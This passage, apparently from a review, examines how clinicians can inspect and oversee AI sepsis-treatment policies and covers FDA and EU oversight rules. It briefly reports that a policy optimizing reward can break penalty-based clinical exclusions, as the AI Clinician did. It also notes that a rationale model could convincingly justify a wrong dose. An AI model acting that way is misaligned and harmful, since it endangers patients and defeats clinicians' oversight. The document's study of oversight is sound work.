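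A panel may approve a policy because its display looks clear and professional. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people rated one of the least informative explanations almost the highest for understanding. To check for this, the hospital can show each doctor half the states with explanations and half without, in random order. If explanations raise approval of the planted faults as much as approval of the sound items, the doctors are responding to the presentation.

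The opposite problem is a reviewer who rejects anything new. Suppose one doctor catches 17 of 20 planted faults and rejects 8 of 40 sound items, while a second doctor catches 19 of the faults but rejects 34 of the sound items. The second doctor has a higher hit rate (95% compared with 85%) but also a much higher false-alarm rate (85% compared with 20%), so the second doctor's rejections are weak evidence of a fault. If most of the sound items the second doctor rejected are unusual treatments, that doctor is probably judging by familiarity.

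Sometimes the doctors review a tree that no longer matches the network's policy. The developers may retrain the network in March while the panel is still reading a tree they distilled in January. Even without retraining, the tree and the network can disagree more often if the hospital starts to admit patients of a kind on whom their decisions differ. A fall in fidelity is a sign of either problem, so the developers should measure fidelity again on recent patients.

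A repair may also fix only the cases that the panel saw. Suppose the doctors find 12 patients in shock whom the policy leaves untreated, and the developers add these patients to the training data with the correct treatment. If the new policy treats all 12 correctly but fails on 5 of 12 similar patients, it has learned the examples rather than the general rule. The hospital can discover this only if it kept some similar cases out of the training data. It should also check a random sample of cases, because the repair may have changed the policy's behaviour elsewhere.

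To prevent forbidden actions, a fixed rule that overrides the policy is safer than retraining with a penalty. Zhao warns that if hard clinical exclusions exist only as large negative rewards, the optimization can violate them in exchange for larger rewards elsewhere. The AI Clinician continued to make hazardous recommendations after its developers added such a penalty. However, a fixed rule will also block the action for the rare patient who needs it, so clinicians need a way to make exceptions.

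### Inspection on the Evidence Ladder

A review is one of several kinds of evidence that a hospital needs. Zhao arranges them in an "Evidence Ladder" with six rungs, from defining the problem to monitoring a policy in use. The last column below shows where expert inspection could contribute and is not part of Zhao's framework.

| Rung | Question | What experts could contribute by inspection |
|---|---|---|
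| Formulation | Does the decision problem make clinical sense? | Judge the states, actions and reward, and set the forbidden actions |
| Identification | Can the old records support the comparison? | Notice missing measures of severity and recommendations that rest on few patients |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Little, beyond questioning estimates that look too good |
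| Stress testing | Does performance survive plausible changes? | Choose realistic changes and judge how the policy responds |
| Prospective study | Does the system help in real work? | Decide whether the policy is safe enough to study |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after deployment? | Review the policy again when it or the patients change |

Zhao lists stakeholder review as typical evidence only on the lowest rung, where it serves to check the problem before training begins. The framework has no separate rung for inspecting the finished policy. This is a gap, since experts found the untreated patients in shock and the restarted vasopressor after heart surgery by looking at what trained policies did. But the low position is also reasonable, because higher rungs depend on the lower ones without replacing them. A sensible reward does not show that patients benefit, and a badly chosen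 reward is still a flaw even if the trial succeeds.

A hospital can test a policy prospectively in stages. It can first run the policy silently, recording its advice without showing it to anyone, then offer the advice to a few clinicians, and only then compare outcomes in a controlled study. The silent stage suits inspection particularly well because it supplies new cases from the hospital's current patients, and reviewers can ask the doctors who treated them why their decisions differed from the policy's while they still remember.

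Zhao also proposes that each policy carry an evidence card showing the highest rung it has reached. The card would list the components of the reward, who chose them, the share of decisions without reliable support in the data, the policies that developers rejected, and the conditions that would make the chosen policy unacceptable. A hospital could add the results of its review, including how it selected the states, the hit and false-alarm rates for each kind of fault, and any unresolved suspicions. The ladder and the card are mainly useful for keeping people from mistaking one kind of evidence for another. Both come from a single-author narrative review, and Zhao does not present the card as a form of certification.

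### A review display without reviewers

The sepsis system in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* includes a display for clinicians, but the study did not test it with any. The system, called R-LLMC, recommends treatment in these steps:

1. A language model that has learned to imitate clinicians reads the patient's measurements and gives each of the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor a probability.
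2. The program draws eight candidates at random according to these probabilities, so some may be the same.
3. A separate network, trained on patients' outcomes, estimates the value of each candidate. It makes two estimates, and the program prefers candidates on which the two roughly agree.
4. The program recommends the remaining candidate with the highest value.
5. Another language model receives the chosen action and the patient's recent measurements, and writes a rationale.

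The rationale is written after the treatment is chosen, so a persuasive argument cannot affect the choice. But the model that writes it is not given the value estimates behind that choice, so it cannot provide the actual reason. It was trained on explanations of doctors' recorded treatments that a model, not clinicians, had written. The researchers state that the rationale describes the visible evidence and does not reconstruct the decision.

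The researchers illustrate a review with one patient. The system recommends continuing fluid at the highest of its four dose bands, although the patient has stable blood pressure and normal lactate and has already received a lot of fluid. The reviewer in the example lowers the dose to the lowest band. The display does make such a discrepancy visible, as the researchers observe, but they wrote the reviewer's response themselves. Real clinicians might miss the discrepancy or accept the rationale, as the antidepressant and dermatology studies suggest.

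This would be easy to test because the rationale model accepts whatever action it receives. Researchers could give it a deliberately wrong dose and see how convincing a justification it writes. They could then show the dose to some clinicians with the justification and to others without it, and compare how many in each group reject the dose.

The researchers also calculated how likely the system was to start each treatment in 1,500 early states, arranged by blood pressure and lactate. This analysis is more useful than the display for reviewing the whole policy. The system started vasopressors mostly when pressure was low and lactate high, as a clinician would expect, but it often started fluids even in stable patients. The researchers did not compare these patterns with guidelines, and an average over many patients could hide mistakes in treating a small group, such as those with fluid in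 their lungs.

R-LLMC has reached the estimation rung, with some stress testing. On a scale from −1 to 1, its estimated value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians' on held-out patients from the database used for training. At a second hospital, the estimated advantage was only 0.058, and the confidence interval included zero. The researchers say it needs prospective evaluation before any clinical use.

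### Decision support and the FDA

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation can determine whether software counts as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) traces the rule to the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, in which Congress exempted some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exemption in guidance that is not legally binding. The FDA revised the 2022 version on 6 January 2026, issued a minor correction on 29 January, and lists the January 2026 guidance as final.

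According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software must meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns, such as a continuous heart trace. It must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a professional's judgement without directing it. Its purpose must also include enabling the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that nobody relies primarily on the software.

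For this last criterion, FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, the inputs, the data and methods behind the algorithm, and the results of validation studies, all in plain language. The software should also point out missing or unexpected values for the patient. One of FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but it fails the criterion because it does not adequately disclose its inputs, describe its data in enough detail or show which variables most influenced the recommendation.

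A sepsis policy like the AI Clinician would probably count as a device. FDA considers professionals unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of urgent recommendations, so software for time-critical decisions does not meet the criterion. It gives sepsis alarm software as an example of a device. A policy that recommends one specific dose may also direct the doctor's judgement too closely. By contrast, FDA lists software that reads a daily blood panel and suggests several options for intravenous fluids as potentially exempt. The boundary is unclear because FDA has not defined "time critical" (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

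The criterion requires that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but developers do not have to show that professionals catch errors when they review it. FDA says developers may need usability testing, but sets no minimum rate for catching errors. This is a weakness, given how little the biased model's heatmaps helped clinicians. FDA excludes urgent decisions partly because of automation bias, but clinicians in several studies followed wrong advice even when the decision was not urgent. A developer could strengthen the case for an exemption by planting faults in the usability test and reporting how many the clinicians rejected.

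### Human oversight in the EU

The current text of the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while they are in use. These systems include many medical devices. The provider must enable the people overseeing a system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it.

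Article 14 deals mainly with people rejecting a system's outputs while it is in use. It does not require a panel to inspect the whole policy beforehand, although a provider could use such a review to decide what overseers need to know. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that other articles cover risk management, data, accuracy and robustness. Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors, and overseers who are aware of automation bias may still fail to resist it. Its only rule about several reviewers applies to remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement and border control.

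These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. According to the National Law Review, the earlier date applies to critical infrastructure and the later one to medical devices. A power-grid policy might fall outside the rules, because the amended definition of a safety component excludes software used only to optimize performance.

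A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. How the rules apply to medical devices could also change again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would simplify the rules for medical devices and amend the list of product laws in Annex I.
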